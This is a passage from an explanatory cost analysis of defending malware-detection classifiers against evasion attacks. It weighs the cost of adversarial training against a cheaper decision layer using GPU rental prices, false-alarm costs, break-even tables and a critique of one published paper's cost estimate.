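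*Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026), a German stock-market report, gives two hourly prices for an H100 from the cloud company Nebius. The list price was $4.50 in early December, while customers who accepted interruptible machines had paid $1.34 on average over the previous 30 days. If the run takes 365,000 GPU-hours, hardening every update would add $18 million a year at the interruptible price and $59 million at the list price. Nebius can take interruptible machines back at any time, so the training program would have to save its progress and restart.

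Operators also can't count on prices falling as chips age. H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to Andreessen Horowitz data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In December, S&P Global Energy launched daily US price assessments for on-demand and interruptible rentals of the H100 and three newer chips. These assessments are a better basis for a budget than a price from last year's plan. Buying faster hardware doesn't necessarily help. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) found that newer processors shortened training, but that the added expense and power use far outpaced the small gains in accuracy.

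At the measured rate, which is lower than the K+1 rule gives, 12 hardened updates would add $18 million at the original price. Using interruptible machines as well would reduce that to just under $9 million, still more than 35 times the cost of the decision layer.

At H100 prices, $0.00001 buys only 13 milliseconds of GPU time, enough for a probe or a small classifier but not for a second pass through a large model. But the layer can be far more elaborate here. At the higher of the two prices estimated earlier, the operation defence that Arce and colleagues tested would cost about $5 million a year for this traffic. That is far more than the cost of hardening the small detector, but only about a seventh of the cost of hardening the large model.

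### Where the answer changes

The table shows how far each assumption would have to change on its own before hardening became cheaper than the decision layer. The figures still exclude losses from evasion.

| Assumption changed | Starting value | Small detector: hardening is cheaper | Large model: hardening is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra false alarms from the hardened model, per 10,000 files | 1 | below 0.53 | never |
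| Cost of each false alarm or review | $1 | below $0.41 | never |
| Files scanned per day | 10 million | below 3.2 million | never |
| Layer's extra computing per file | $0.00001 | above $0.00006 | above $0.0099 |
| Extra files the layer sends to analysts per day | 200 | above 670 | above 99,000 |

In the small case, the two costs are close. Hardening would be cheaper than the layer if the hardened model raised 500 extra false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and few operators could predict before training which number they will get. Volume matters because the layer's upkeep is the same however many files it handles. At 1 million files a day, hardening costs about $87,000 a year, compared with $144,000 for the layer, but at 100 million it costs $3.7 million, compared with $1.2 million for the layer.

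Updating the small detector weekly instead of monthly adds little to its computing bill, raising the extra computing cost from $218 to $944 a year, though a full adaptive test of every weekly release would add another $168,000. For the large model, each update avoided saves $3 million. Even so, a hardened model that raised no extra false alarms would have to stay in service for more than 15 years before it cost less than the decision layer.

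The result for the large model depends mainly on whether hardening requires repeating the whole training run, since robust fine-tuning of an existing model may be enough. One of the larger CLIP models described earlier took 576 GPU-hours to fine-tune, or about $1,600 at $2.74 an hour. If an operator could harden its model for that price, 12 updates would cost $19,000 instead of $36 million, and false alarms would again be the largest cost. The decision layer would then cost less only if the fine-tuned model raised more than about 0.5 extra false alarms per 10,000 files, nearly the same break-even point as for the small detector. An operator should find out how much robustness a fine-tuning run of a few thousand dollars provides before budgeting millions for training.

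### Losses from attacks that still work

These totals favour the layer only if it stops about as many attacks as hardening does. The invoice example used a loss of $200 per delivered malicious file, which is too high for an average. At that rate, a detector that misses 30% of 100,000 malicious files a day would lead to losses of more than $2 billion a year. Many missed files do no harm because nobody opens them or another defence stops them, so this comparison uses an assumed average loss of $10 per missed file.

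Hardening the small detector is then worth its extra $173,000 if it stops at least 47 more malicious files a day than the layer does. The hardened large model would have to stop about 9,900 more a day. At $200 per file, three extra files a day are enough to justify hardening the small detector, so a small difference in protection can matter more than all the costs in the table.

In the malware study, hardening on new files alone cut the success rate of the MalGuise attack from 12.9% to 5.1%. Suppose attackers use MalGuise on 1,000 files a day that the detector would otherwise catch. Hardening stops 78 of the 129 that would have evaded it. At $10 per evasion, the decision layer must stop at least 31 to remain the better choice, which would cut the attack's success rate to about 9.8%. That looks achievable, but an operator would have to test it.

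The same losses apply to unaltered malware. For this service, the 39-point drop in detection from the 18.40-hour defence would mean 39,000 more missed files a day, or $142 million a year at $10 per file. Hardening on new files alone barely lowers detection and would cost $9 a year in computing. The 18.40-hour defence is therefore a poor choice, though its $221 computing cost is a useful upper limit.

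Hardening a classifier against more than one attack costs more. Protection against PGD did not carry over to MalGuise, or vice versa, so Li and colleagues suggest running separately hardened models side by side and flagging a file if any of them does. They warn that this could raise the false-positive rate. If two such models each added one false alarm per 10,000 files, and the alarms didn't overlap, the added alarms would cost $730,000 a year.

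### A published comparison in dollars

The closest published comparison of this kind is *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025). The paper's add-on runs a malware detector ten times on each file with random parts of the network switched off. If the answers vary a lot, it checks the file again using features that are harder to manipulate. It also rounds feature values more coarsely for files the detector is uncertain about, which removes some small changes made by an attacker.

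| Defence | Attack success | Malware detected | Their cost per day for 1 million files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 93.0% | $133 |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 91.8% | $1,334 |
| Majority vote over pieces of the file | 43.3% | 90.3% | $534 |
| Coarser feature values only | 58.2% | 91.9% | $173 |
| Their add-on | 34.4% | 93.0% | $235 |

They conclude that the add-on saves $401,000 a year compared with adversarial training, which is almost certainly wrong. They assume that adversarial training makes computing cost ten times as much for every file, but by their own account, earlier work describes an 8- to 12-fold increase in training time, which is incurred only once per update. A hardened network scores files as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. With that corrected, adversarial training costs $133 a day to run, and the add-on costs about $37,000 a year more. Adversarial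 training would therefore be cheaper unless its extra training cost more than $37,000 a year.

The $133 covers only the rent for one H100 for 24 hours at $5.56 an hour. At the measured speed, scoring a million files takes 49 seconds and costs about 8 cents in computing, excluding feature extraction.

Their detection figures are more useful. Adversarial training stopped 5.8 percentage points more of the attacks than the add-on did but caught 1.2 points less of the unaltered malware. By the break-even formula for lost accuracy, it catches more malware overall only if attackers alter more than 17% of malicious files. The result might differ at a realistic threshold, because the add-on wrongly flags 9% of legitimate files by their definition of clean accuracy.

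Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also cite industry reports that security budgets allow $0.0001 to $0.001 per file. For 10 million files a day, that is $365,000 to $3.65 million a year. The cost of the decision layer is within the lower figure, the hardened small detector costs slightly more than that figure, and hardening the large model at every update costs ten times the upper figure.

### A layer now and robust training at the next update

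An operator facing a new attack can use both defences, adjusting the decision layer at once and adding attacks to its next scheduled training run.

For the large model, an unscheduled hardened release costs the full $4 million for training and about $10,000 for release work. Waiting for the planned update reduces the added cost to $3 million. A model this expensive may well get only two updates a year, so the wait could last six months, during which the layer costs about $121,000. If each missed malicious file costs $10, waiting is still cheaper unless the layer misses at least 490 more of them a day than a hardened model would.

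If the large model does get monthly updates, the operator can harden one of the 12 and keep the layer all year for about $3.3 million, compared with $36.4 million for hardening all 12. This is partly an experiment, because the next ordinary training run may remove the added robustness. The operator should compare evasion before and after the hardened release, and harden the following update only if the attacks stopped are worth another $3 million. At $10 per file, that means stopping about 10,000 files a day for a month.

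The small detector needs a different plan. An unscheduled release costs about $10,000, roughly the same as running the layer for two weeks, so there is little reason to build a layer just to cover the gap between monthly updates. An operator that already has one can use it while a hardened candidate is tested. Attacking only the new files adds about half an hour, or 52 cents, to each training run, so the operator can train a hardened candidate every month and run it on live traffic without acting on its results. If the current model raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, another 500 should be obvious within a day. The operator can then release the candidate in months when it adds fewer than 500 and keep the ordinary model in the others.

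Either way, the operator needs to check the layer's thresholds against the hardened model's scores before release. An operator that keeps both defences pays for both, but may be able to send fewer files to analysts once the model catches more of the altered ones. For the small detector, ending the 200 extra reviews a day would save $73,000 a year, far more than the hardened training runs cost.
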